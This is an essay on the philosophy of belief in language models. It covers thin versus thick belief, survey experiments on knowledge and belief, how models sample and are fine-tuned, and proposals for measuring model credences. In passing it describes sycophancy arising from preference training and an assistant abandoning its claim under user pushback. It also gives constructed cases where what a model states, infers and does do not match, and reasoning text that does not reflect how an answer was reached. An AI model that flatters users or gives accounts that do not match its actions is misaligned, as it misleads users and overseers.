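# Do language models believe what they say? Assertion, consequence and action in thin and thick accounts of belief

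## What belief is, and how a language model comes to state a sentence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. When a user asks an assistant for the capital of Peru or a museum's opening hours, it returns a sentence that looks like a statement of fact. Whether the system believes that sentence is a question in the philosophy of mind. Philosophers disagree, partly because they disagree about what belief requires. The question also matters in practice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers define deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming in terms of a model's beliefs and intentions. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so a system with no beliefs cannot lie, even when its statements are false.

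### Belief as an attitude

Philosophers use "believe" without the doubt it suggests in the everyday phrase "I believe so". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), belief is the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that a mug is on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes people can have towards a proposition, so one person may believe it while another doubts it and a third merely hopes it is true.

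At any moment, only a few of a person's beliefs are in mind. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but he rarely thinks about ties. When he does think that plaid ties are hideous, his belief is *occurrent*; the rest of the time, it is stored as a *dispositional* belief. Some beliefs may not be stored separately at all. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody supposes that a brain stores each of these beliefs separately. Philosophers call such beliefs *implicit*, and one proposal is that a person implicitly believes whatever they could swiftly derive from their stored beliefs. The proposal is vague about how swift the derivation must be.

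People also hold beliefs with more or less confidence. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and the usual way to measure it is with a bet. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, so they should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open and nothing if it is shut.

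Outright belief is believing something with no number attached. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues that it is not the same as having a credence above some threshold. Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that her chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether her ticket will lose. When the ticket wins, Lottie has not been mistaken about anything. She would have been mistaken if she had believed that it would lose, so she did not believe it, despite her credence of 0.9999. Raising the threshold to 1 doesn't solve the problem. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the chance of at least one tails is 1, and an equally cautious person can have a credence of 1 that tails will come up without outright believing it.

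According to Williamson, Lottie lacks a disposition to use "my ticket will lose" as a premise when she works out what to do. A person with that disposition might throw the ticket away. The account is attractive, but anyone who accepts it has already taken a side on whether belief requires a readiness to act.

### Three families of theory

*Representationalists* hold that to believe something is to have an inner state with the right content and the right role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. Something in Kai's head now represents that fact, stays in memory, and comes back days later during a video about molluscs. To count as a belief, the representation must also be available for relevant inferences and for working out means to ends, a condition philosophers sometimes describe as being in the "belief box". Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an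 inner language, while Fred Dretske took them to be states whose function is to track features of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this view.

*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to assent to it, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what it implies once someone points out the implication, and to rely on it when making plans. They treat the inner mechanism behind these dispositions as incidental. Older versions of the view counted only outward behaviour. More liberal versions, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, also count private reactions like silent inner speech, so on these versions a Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and never show it.

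*Interpretationists* start from how an observer makes sense of behaviour. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. An observer can predict all this far more simply by assuming that she is broadly rational and believes a hurricane may be coming than by tracking her muscles and nerves. For Daniel Dennett, having the belief consists in fitting such a pattern, and he accepts that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds background conditions because some pure versions might credit thermometers with beliefs.

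To apply any of these views to a language model, one has to know what goes on when it produces a sentence.

### From probabilities to a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, offers an illustration: after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and ever smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The loop ends when the pick is a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. If $c$ is the text already there, the probability of continuing with the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is a product of single steps:

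$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Always picking the most probable token makes text repetitive, so most systems sample with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to total 1. As an invented example, suppose only four tokens can follow "The museum is closed on": "Mondays" at 0.80, "Tuesdays" at 0.10, "Sundays" at 0.06 and "public" (as in public holidays) at 0.04. At a temperature of 0.5, "Mondays" rises to about 0.98. At a temperature of 2, it drops to 0.54 and "Tuesdays" rises to 0.19, so the same model with the same prompt would name Tuesdays in nearly one run out of five.

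The 0.80 is a probability for a piece of text, not a credence. If the model split that share between "Mondays" and "Monday", each word's probability would be lower, although nothing about the museum would have changed. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no easy way to get from the probability of tokens to a credence in a proposition.

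The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false, so a claim that many pages repeat becomes probable whether it is a fact or a myth. The resulting pretrained model does little besides continue text, and it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

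*Fine-tuning* turns this model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. (InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used roughly 13,000 responses written by people.) Then annotators rank different answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that this network scores highly. People like agreeable answers as well as accurate ones, and Barolo traces sycophancy to this step. Developers don't need annotators for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A fine-tuned model still produces text one token at a time, but the new training has changed the probabilities it draws from.

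A model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, and only the input changes. At every turn, the surrounding software feeds the model the conversation so far, usually with the developer's instructions at the top, up to a maximum length called the context window. A fact in an answer can therefore come from the weights, as a result of training, or from the text of the conversation. A model together with one such text is called an *instance*. The exact text matters, sometimes more than it should. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the choice or even just the order of words in a prompt can change the answer.

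Many current models write *reasoning text* before they answer. Developers train them to do this mainly by rewarding correct final answers in domains such as mathematics and coding, and the interface hides the reasoning or displays it separately. The text helps because it becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can work through a problem in many steps instead of one or two. The text is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and that some models did better after training on nonsensical steps.

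Output can also have effects beyond the screen. Developers train models to write a structured request when a task calls for one, naming a function and its inputs, such as a weather lookup for Vienna. A program around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the *harness*, executes the request and pastes the result into the conversation. The same arrangement can send emails, run code or buy tickets. So for a language model, stating something and doing something both start with writing a string of tokens, and the string becomes an action when a program executes it.

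Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the kind of inference some people make when they conclude that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in it. It ignores fine-tuning, which optimises the model for more than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. By the same logic, an animal that evolved under selection for reproduction would do nothing but reproduce. Their argument leaves open whether models have beliefs, and answering that requires looking at what trained models do.

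### A constructed example: the museum

The following example is constructed, and the answers in it come from no actual model.

A visitor to a city asks an assistant about a museum, and the assistant asserts, "The museum is closed on Mondays." The visitor then asks whether they can see the special exhibition next Monday. The exhibition is inside the museum and no special opening is planned, so the answer is no. This question tests whether the assistant draws a *consequence* of what it stated. Later the visitor, who is free next Monday and Tuesday, tells the assistant to book a visit. The assistant's booking tool accepts any date; if it rejected Mondays, a Tuesday booking would not be evidence about the assistant. The test of *action* is which date the assistant requests.

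Suppose the assistant correctly answers the exhibition question by saying that the museum is closed on Monday, but then books a visit for Monday. It has passed the consequence test but failed the action test. This might happen because the visitor mentioned Monday several times, the sentence about opening hours is now far back in the conversation, and the booking request requires a date.

The reverse could also happen. Asked about next Monday, the assistant might say yes, on the grounds that the exhibition runs until the end of the month. Much text about exhibitions and dates concerns how long they run, so this is a plausible continuation. But when it makes the booking, the assistant first writes out its reasoning, lists the opening days, and picks Tuesday. These explanations are guesses, though the model does compute each output from the text so far, and no separate mechanism checks that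 its answers and bookings agree.

Both failures are hard to interpret. A ticket clerk who has known for years that the museum is closed on Mondays may still book someone in for a Monday at the end of a long shift, and his colleagues would say that he slipped, not that he never believed it was closed. Cognitive scientists separate competence from performance for this reason. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to models in both directions, since a model may fail for a reason unrelated to the ability in question, or succeed by relying on a shallow regularity in its training text. The sign on the museum door, by contrast, carries the same sentence that the assistant wrote, and nobody thinks the sign believes it. The assistant does more than the sign but, in these two runs, less than one would normally expect of the clerk.

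Functionalism, a common view of belief, defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four links that functionalists often treat as characteristic of belief. Reflecting on premises one believes typically leads to believing what plainly follows from them. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically leads to believing that it is red. Wanting something, and believing that an action would bring it about, typically leads to an intention to act. Believing something typically leads to asserting it, when conditions favour sincerity. The first, third and fourth links correspond closely to the three tests of consequence, action and assertion. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and the list doesn't settle whether a system has beliefs if it shows one link reliably and another hardly at all.

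Experiments can measure how often a model's outputs fit together, but someone still has to decide how closely they must fit to count as belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* assesses whether a single underlying belief state could account for a model's different outputs, but deliberately leaves open which characteristics would justify the word "belief". On a thin notion, the assistant might believe that the museum is closed on Mondays simply because it stores that proposition as true, even if it books a visit for a Monday. A thick notion requires more. Which of these does belief require: stating the sentence, drawing its consequence, or acting on it?

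## The distinction between thin and thick belief

The labels "thin" and "thick" come from *Belief through thick and thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2013), which starts with two people whose beliefs are hard to determine. The first, Michael, is an elected official whose speeches stress helping the poor. He knows the facts and figures and can quantify what aid would do for society. Over the years he gives fewer of these speeches, and on the day of a crucial vote on new aid legislation he does nothing to support it, though doing so would have almost no downside for him. The question is whether Michael believes that the legislation is important.

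Stewart is a physics student. His parents taught him that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and he has always accepted this. At university he learns to explain the heliocentric theory and the evidence for it. In his final exam he writes that the earth revolves around the sun and gets a perfect score for his description of the theory. Does Stewart believe that the earth revolves around the sun?

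The three philosophers are inclined to say both that each man believes the proposition and that he doesn't, because he seems to believe it on an intellectual level but not on a practical one. They suspect that "believe" has two senses, and that each answer is right in one of them.

### What thin and thick belief require

A *thin* belief is a "bare cognitive pro-attitude", a stance in favour of a proposition's truth and nothing else. Someone thinly believes that a museum is closed on Mondays if they represent the proposition as true and store it as information. They needn't like the fact, endorse it emotionally, avow it, or promote any agenda that makes sense given it.

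A *thick* belief is a thin belief with some emotion or conation (wanting or striving) added. A person can thicken a thin belief by liking that the proposition is true, endorsing it emotionally, avowing or assenting to it, or promoting an agenda that makes sense given it. Thin belief requires none of these four, and the list is open-ended. Anyone who has a thick belief also has the thin one, but not vice versa, and both can be occurrent or dispositional. Buckwalter and colleagues offer this account as a first approximation. They suspect that degrees of confidence belong to thick belief, because feeling and readiness to assert come in degrees, whereas a representation is either in the mind or not.

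Dretske's view of belief as an inner representation is close to the thin sense. David Hume had a thick notion of belief. He asked how believing something differs from imagining it. The content can be the same, and people store imagined scenes in memory too, so he concluded that the difference is a feeling that influences the passions and governs action.

### Evidence from ordinary speakers

The evidence for two senses comes from a dispute about knowledge. Most epistemologists accept the *entailment thesis*, that anyone who knows something also believes it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested whether other people accept it too, with a story about a student called Kate. She has studied hard for a history exam and reviewed the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times. The last question asks for that date, but a warning that time is nearly up makes her nervous and her mind goes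 blank. She decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603", which is correct. Of the participants asked whether Kate knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, 87% said yes, compared with only 37% of those asked whether she believes it.

David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer had two objections. The first was that different people had answered the two questions, so the study hadn't shown that any one person would grant Kate knowledge but deny her belief. When Rose and Schaffer put both questions to the same people, over half did so, and they made up 64% of those who said that she knew. Their results gave more support to the second objection, that the word "believes" had made people look for an occurrent belief, which Kate plainly lacked while her mind was blank. They asked instead whether she still believed it in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she could not access it. With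 this and similar wordings, roughly 60% ascribed both knowledge and belief.

Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood then wrote stories in which nothing blocks access to the information. In one, Cassie, a border collie, barks four times when asked what 2+2 is, and 28% of participants said that she knows the answer but doesn't believe it. In another, which was the model for Stewart's story, Karen answers "true" in an exam to the statement that the earth revolves around the sun. Unlike Stewart's story, hers says outright that she holds that it does not. In her case, 46% of participants said that she knows the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it.

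Buckwalter and colleagues attribute these results to participants understanding "believe" thickly. They ran three online experiments with participants in the United States. In the first (329 people, Karen's story) and the second (322 people, Cassie's), each participant saw one of three versions. One was the original, and another kept the questions but thickened the story, so that Karen tells her friends she cannot deny the evidence that the earth revolves around the sun, or Cassie barks the answers to help other dogs. The last kept the original story but thinned the question, asking whether Karen or Cassie "at least on some level" *thinks* the proposition is true. The third experiment (102 people) had no story and used only the thinned question, about whether God thinks that 2+2=4. All participants also answered a question about knowledge. Some of the knowledge figures below are sums of the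 reported response patterns.

| Version | Knows | Believes, or thinks | Knows but does not believe, or think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen, original | 45% | 11% | 37% |
| Karen, thickened story | 82% | 61% | 29% |
| Karen, thinned question | 47% | 66% | 12% |
| Cassie, original | 48% | 48% | 16% |
| Cassie, thickened story | 67% | 66% | 16% |
| Cassie, thinned question | 49% | 70% | 8% |
| God, thinned question | 61% | 61% | 7% |

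The last column matters most for the entailment thesis. In earlier studies, 10 to 20% of people were willing to say that someone knows a falsehood, so the experimenters set 15% as the threshold for noise. With the thinned question, all three figures fall below it. Another 100 people read one of the original stories and answered both belief questions, and their answers to the two also differed. For Karen, 52% said that she thinks it on some level and 20% that she believes it; for Cassie, the figures were 68% and 46%.

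### What the experiments can establish

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had already raised the concern that some people may read "think" in this kind of question as "guess" or "suspect". To check, Buckwalter and colleagues told 107 people about Sloan, a student who skips every class and picks the right value of the gravitational constant at random. Only 28% said that Sloan thinks, at least on some level, that his answer is right, and 23% said that he believes it. So most people don't treat just any guess as belief when they answer the thinned question.

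Another objection, which they credit to discussion with the philosopher Joshua Knobe, is harder to answer. A story in which Karen endorses the proposition should raise belief ascription even if "believe" has only one sense. They reply that the two changes should be considered together, since thinning the question also raises ascription while the story stays the same. But both changes also affected answers about *knowledge*. When Karen's remark to her friends was added, the share of readers who said she knows rose from 45% to 82%. Readers had apparently changed their minds about whether she accepts the proposition at all, and thin belief consists in accepting it. The wording of the thinned question has a similar problem. In a follow-up with 64 people, the experimenters added "at least on some level" to the knowledge question as well, and 80% said that Karen knows, up from 47%. Nobody concludes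 from this that there is a thin kind of knowledge. The phrase seems to make people more willing to apply whatever verb follows it, which could account for much of the rise from 11% to 66%.

The experiments do support the weaker conclusion that having information often isn't enough for ordinary speakers to say that someone "believes" it. Across several stories and three research teams, many people credited someone with the information but didn't say that the person believed it. It remains open whether ordinary speakers have two concepts of belief or one concept with a standard that shifts with the wording.

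None of this settles what belief is. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kelp, which would not be a plant even if a survey showed that most people call it one. The paper still gives ordinary usage some weight, because usage indicates roughly which phenomenon a scientific theory should describe. The experiments offer even less guidance about machines. Murray and his co-authors had also asked about a cash register, but Buckwalter and colleagues left that case out because it raises the question of whether machines have minds at all. They do suggest in passing that it sounds odd to say that a simple computer "believes" what it represents, and less odd to say that it thinks so on some level.

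### From emotion to inference and action

Thick belief in this sense is largely a matter of feeling and motivation. Buckwalter and Turri's *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* treats it the same way and applies the distinction to a long dispute in ethics over whether someone can judge that they ought to do something without feeling motivated to do it. On their account, a thick belief that they ought to do it will motivate them but a thin one need not, so the two sides have been talking about different kinds of belief.

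Hardly anyone in the debate about language models asks whether a model is pleased that the museum is closed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, frame the debate as being about internal representations and dispositions to act. From here on, therefore, "thin belief" keeps the meaning given above, and "thick belief" means thin belief plus drawing the proposition's consequences and acting on it.

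The new usage changes the substance of the distinction. Acting on a proposition is close to one of the four ways of thickening a belief, promoting an agenda that makes sense given it, but inference is not among the four. In the original cases, inference is even evidence of thin belief. Michael's ability to work out what aid would achieve is a reason to say that, on some level, he thinks the legislation is important. On the new usage, he has the inference that thick belief adds to thin belief, but not the action.

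One reason to count inference among the additions is that the sign on the museum door stores the information but infers nothing from it. Where to draw the line is still a choice, and Grzankowski and colleagues call the general difficulty the "specificity problem". Human beliefs usually come with much else, such as discomfort when evidence counts against them. On a fine-grained account, this discomfort is part of belief, so a system without it may have no beliefs. On a coarse-grained account such as Dennett's, a chess computer could have beliefs. We cannot tell from facts about people which accompaniments are essential to belief and which are merely common in our species.

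### Avowal with nothing to thicken

Avowal was on the original list of things that thicken a belief, but this criterion is hard to apply to language models. In the experiments, Karen's belief becomes thick because she tells her friends about it, and readers assume that a person who says such a thing is expressing an attitude she has. A language model can produce the same sentence because the developer's instructions contain it, because the user asked for a story, or because sampling happened to produce the word "Mondays". The model may have stored nothing as true. It would then have no thin belief for the avowal to thicken, and so no thick belief either, since thick belief by definition includes thin belief.

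Avowal is a problem in the human cases too. If it were enough to thicken a belief, Michael's years of speeches and the sentence Stewart wrote in his exam would give both men thick beliefs, but the two cases were meant to show that they lack them. Counting only sincere avowals does not help, because sincere speakers say what they believe, and so one would have to know what Michael believes before deciding whether his speeches express it. Avowal is therefore better treated as possible evidence of a thin belief than as part of a thick one.

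Finding out whether a model has a thin belief therefore requires evidence other than the model's own statements. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, look for belief-like representations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. A probe can detect a pattern that doesn't affect what the model does, so philosophers have proposed standards for such findings. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use is more than thin belief strictly requires, because a stored proposition that never affects any output could be a thin belief but would fail this standard.

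### Other undemanding notions for machines

Philosophers writing about AI have proposed several notions that each leave out something full human belief may involve. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), introduces *quasi-belief*. A system quasi-believes a proposition if an observer can use an appropriate scheme to interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, which leaves open whether a quasi-believer is also a believer. People can then ask whether an assistant quasi-believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, and use the answer to predict its bookings, without first settling that question. To the objection that models are too erratic to interpret this way, he replies that a core of consistency is enough.

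Chalmers accepts that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, even a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Congdon (2025) considers this a weakness in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran on simple scripts, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like a matter of degree. Congdon argues that someone must eventually determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. This is a fair objection to ending the inquiry at quasi-belief, but researchers can still use the term before that question is settled.

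The asterisk in *belief\** comes from Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. In his version of dispositionalism, belief partly depends on conscious experience, and belief\* is what remains if one drops the experience. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets conditions roughly like these:

- It consistently says so when asked directly.
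- It often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
- When the fact, together with its other beliefs\*, plainly implies something that matters to the text ahead, it commonly states the implication or enters a state that makes stating it easier.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence turns up against the fact.

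In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to ascribe a belief\* to the model in this case, but he found models of that time stable enough to ascribe beliefs\* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France. He thinks that a robot with all the right behaviour but no conscious experience would be, at best, an in-between case of belief without the asterisk.

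Grzankowski, Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street defend what one might call lean mental kinds. Their example is "F-belief", named after Fodor, which is an inner state with the content and causal role that representationalists require. This might be incomplete as an account of human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotional texture. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it could still pick out a real kind of mental state, and that a language model that met the conditions would have a state of that kind. They consider the objection that this makes the claim trivial, since a model will of course have beliefs if "belief" is defined modestly enough. They reply that Fodor's conditions are not arbitrary, because they isolate something that plays a real role in minds. This reply succeeds only if the conditions do pick out a real kind. Grzankowski and colleagues present the claim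 that models sometimes meet the conditions as a working hypothesis.

These notions can differ from thin belief, though they are easily confused with it. Suppose a model has stored a fact in its weights, but the fact never influences anything it writes. If storage is enough for thin belief, the model has one. It has no F-belief, because the stored state lacks the causal role, and an observer who goes by its behaviour has no grounds for ascribing a quasi-belief or a belief\*. Suppose another model's answers and bookings fit together perfectly, although no single inner state represents the museum as closed. That model could have the quasi-belief and the belief\* without the thin belief or the F-belief. Belief\* and F-belief are also more demanding than they sound, since inference is one of the conditions for belief\*, and F-belief includes belief's usual part in reasoning and action.

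### Eight combinations

Researchers already test for mismatches between what models say and what they do. For example, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) has models choose between two options and compares the attribute that a model says mattered most with how it chooses. A person or machine may or may not assert a claim, draw inferences from it and act on it, which gives eight combinations. In the table, "no" means that the person or machine fails to do the thing or has had no occasion to. The examples are invented unless they name a source or an earlier case.

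| Asserts | Infers | Acts | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A clerk says that the museum is closed on Mondays, tells a visitor that Monday is no good for the exhibition, and books Tuesday. | A nurse's assistant robot described by Schwitzgebel says where the pills are, goes to that drawer, and on finding it empty asks whether somebody moved them. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Michael explains what aid would achieve and does nothing for the bill. | The museum assistant says that the exhibition can't be seen on Monday, then books Monday. |
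| Yes | No | Yes | A driver says that the bridge is shut and takes the detour, but expects a friend who always crosses it to arrive on time. | The museum assistant says that the exhibition can be seen on Monday, then books Tuesday. |
| Yes | No | No | A pupil recites that the earth is round, thinks that ships can fall off the edge, and refuses to sail. | A coding assistant says that a function no longer exists, promises that old scripts calling it will run, and calls it in new code. |
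| No | Yes | Yes | An employee tells no one that the firm is bankrupt, works out that wages will stop, and looks for another job. | A warehouse robot without speech registers a blocked aisle, computes which shelves it can't reach, and takes another route. |
| No | Yes | No | Another employee works out the same thing, tells no one, and goes on spending as before. | A model works out in its hidden reasoning that the museum café must be shut on Monday too, mentions no closure to the visitor, and books Monday. |
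| No | No | Yes | A tenant steps over a broken stair every day without giving it a thought. | A robot vacuum cleaner steers away from a staircase. |
| No | No | No | Kate has learned the date, but her mind is blank and she has not yet written anything. | A model has a fact stored in its weights that no prompt has ever drawn on. |

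## Asserting a sentence and believing it

When a museum clerk tells a visitor that the museum is closed on Mondays, the visitor learns that it is closed on Mondays and that the clerk believes it is. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how odd it sounds when a speaker asserts something and denies believing it, as in "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." Philosophers call this *Moore's paradox*. The oddness is puzzling because the sentence isn't a contradiction. It can rain while someone fails to believe it, and her friends can say so without sounding odd ("It's raining, but she doesn't believe it").

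The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Moore's speaker does this in the first half of her sentence and takes it back in the second. This is also why assertion is evidence of belief. Most speakers are sincere most of the time, so a listener can usually infer what they believe from what they say.

The inference from assertion to belief fails in some familiar cases. A liar says what she believes to be false and relies on her listeners to infer that she believes it. An actor who says on stage that it is raining isn't claiming that it really is, and the audience knows this. Someone reciting a prayer in a language he never learned may not know what the words mean. Kate thought she was guessing when she wrote "1603" in her history exam. Listeners use further evidence to recognize these cases, such as the actor leaving the stage, the guesser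 admitting that she guessed when someone asks how she knows, or the liar telling a friend something different.

Suppose the museum assistant writes, "The museum is closed on Mondays. As a language model, I do not have beliefs." A clerk who said the museum was closed and then said he had no beliefs would be committing Moore's absurdity, asserting something while denying that he believes it. From a chatbot, the second sentence sounds like an ordinary disclaimer. The two sentences are consistent with either of two explanations. Readers may take the first sentence as they take the sign on the museum door, as information that nobody in particular is vouching for. Or the assistant may believe that the museum is closed, and the disclaimer may be a false sentence that it learned in fine-tuning.

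### Belief and opinion

Daniel Dennett, building on work by Ronald de Sousa, argued that the word "belief" covers two different states, which he called belief and opinion. For Dennett, an opinion is a commitment to a sentence, something like a bet that the sentence is true, and only language users can make one. A dog can believe that its dinner is in the kitchen, but it has no opinions. Opinions also differ from beliefs in that they don't come in degrees.

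A person's opinions and beliefs usually agree, but they can differ. A man reads the accident statistics, concludes that flying is safer than driving, and says so to anyone who asks, but then drives six hundred miles because planes frighten him. He has the opinion that flying is safer, but his conduct suggests that he doesn't believe it. For Dennett, people's opinions help to predict what they do only to the extent that those opinions match their beliefs.

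Unlike a dog, a language model is fluent with sentences, but it is doubtful whether it has beliefs. Its fluency doesn't show that it has opinions either, because an opinion requires commitment to a sentence as well as the ability to produce it. If an assistant says that a place is closed on Mondays, then apologises and agrees when a visitor replies, "Are you sure? I think it's open on Mondays," it was not committed to what it said. It would have a better claim to an opinion if it kept to its sentence under this kind of pressure but gave it up when the visitor pasted in a new timetable.

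### The argument that belief aims at truth

There is a quick argument that models have beliefs. They know that Paris is the capital of France, so by the entailment thesis they also believe it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reject it because people can learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow tell a walker about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know about the wildlife. They then give an argument that a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, even granting that its internal states represent the world:

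1. A state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states comes from what training optimises the model to do.
3. Pretraining optimises a model to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text, and nothing else.
4. So an internal state of a pretrained model is correct if it helps to match the text, whether or not it is true.
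5. So no internal state of a pretrained model is a belief.

The claim that belief has truth as its standard rests on a contrast with imagining. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't one. Someone who believes he is head chef is mistaken if he isn't, even if the belief gives him useful confidence in the kitchen. This seems right, but guesses have the same standard. Kate's guess would have been wrong if Elizabeth had died in 1604. So a state could have truth as its standard and still be a guess rather than a belief. Dispositionalists can also deny that a belief must have this standard, because on their view any state with the typical dispositions of belief is a belief, whatever its purpose.

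The weakest premise is that the training objective of the whole model sets the standard for each internal state. Millière and Buckner's comparison with evolution applies here too. If the target of selection set the standard for every part, a human belief would be correct whenever it helped its owner to have children. Biologists judge a heart by whether it pumps, even though hearts exist only because pumping helped animals to reproduce. By analogy, a state inside a pretrained model could have the function of tracking what is true, because tracking it helps to predict text.

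Hofweber and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say a model might well build an internal picture of the world, but a simplified, false picture would fulfill its function if it predicted the text better. That is possible, but a model might also best predict both the pages that repeat a myth and the pages that debunk it by tracking which claim is true and which writers accept it. In that case, a state that got the truth wrong would fail at its function. The training objective alone doesn't determine which of these a model learns to do.

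The premise about pretraining is accurate for a model trained on whatever text was available. Hofweber and colleagues make an exception for text that developers select *because* it is true, but not for text that merely happens to be true. Their reason is that selecting text for its truth makes truth part of the purpose of the training. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same pages, but only the first chose the pages for their truth. The two models have the same weights and give the same answers, yet on this account, oddly, only the first model could have beliefs. Anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on a system's present states and dispositions will reject a premise with this consequence.

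Hofweber and colleagues reach a different conclusion about models that have been fine-tuned, as most models that people use have been. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favours internal states because they contribute to truthfulness. Truth becomes part of what those states are for, and they can become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera could have the same effect, since its states would then respond to what is there. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they themselves believe to be true. Raters also like agreeable answers, as Barolo's account of sycophancy showed, so the reward encourages both truth and flattery. Reward is tied more closely to truth in mathematics and coding, where a program checks the answer. Claims about museum opening hours aren't checked this way, and it remains hard to say whether any particular state in the assistant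 has truth as its standard.

A related argument holds that language models lack beliefs because the demands that belief places on a believer, such as consistency, don't apply to them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is *arational* because no such demands apply to it. One reason to think the demands don't apply to language models either is that their training text contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully ought to contradict itself too, whereas people learn from a world without contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues accept this for pretrained models, but reply that the demand for consistency does apply to a model trained to be truthful, since contradictory claims can't all be true. A representationalist could reply that the demands apply to a state because it is a belief, so one has to know whether a model has beliefs before one can say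 whether the demands apply.

### Reading a credence from the word "yes"

If fine-tuned models have beliefs, it makes sense to ask how strong they are. The probability of a token is not a credence, and Keeling and Street doubted that credences could easily be derived from token probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues propose a method, the *Minimal Assent Connection*, that measures a model's credence in $p$ by the probability it gives to an affirmative reply when asked, "Is it the case that $p$?"

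The probability of the word "yes" would be too low as a measure, because a model can also assent with "yeah", "indeed" or a longer phrase. So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, which gives $as(p)$, and of all the ways of dissenting, which gives $ds(p)$. The two don't add up to 1, because a model may also dodge the question, for instance by saying that it can't comment on such matters. The credence leaves the dodges out:

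$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

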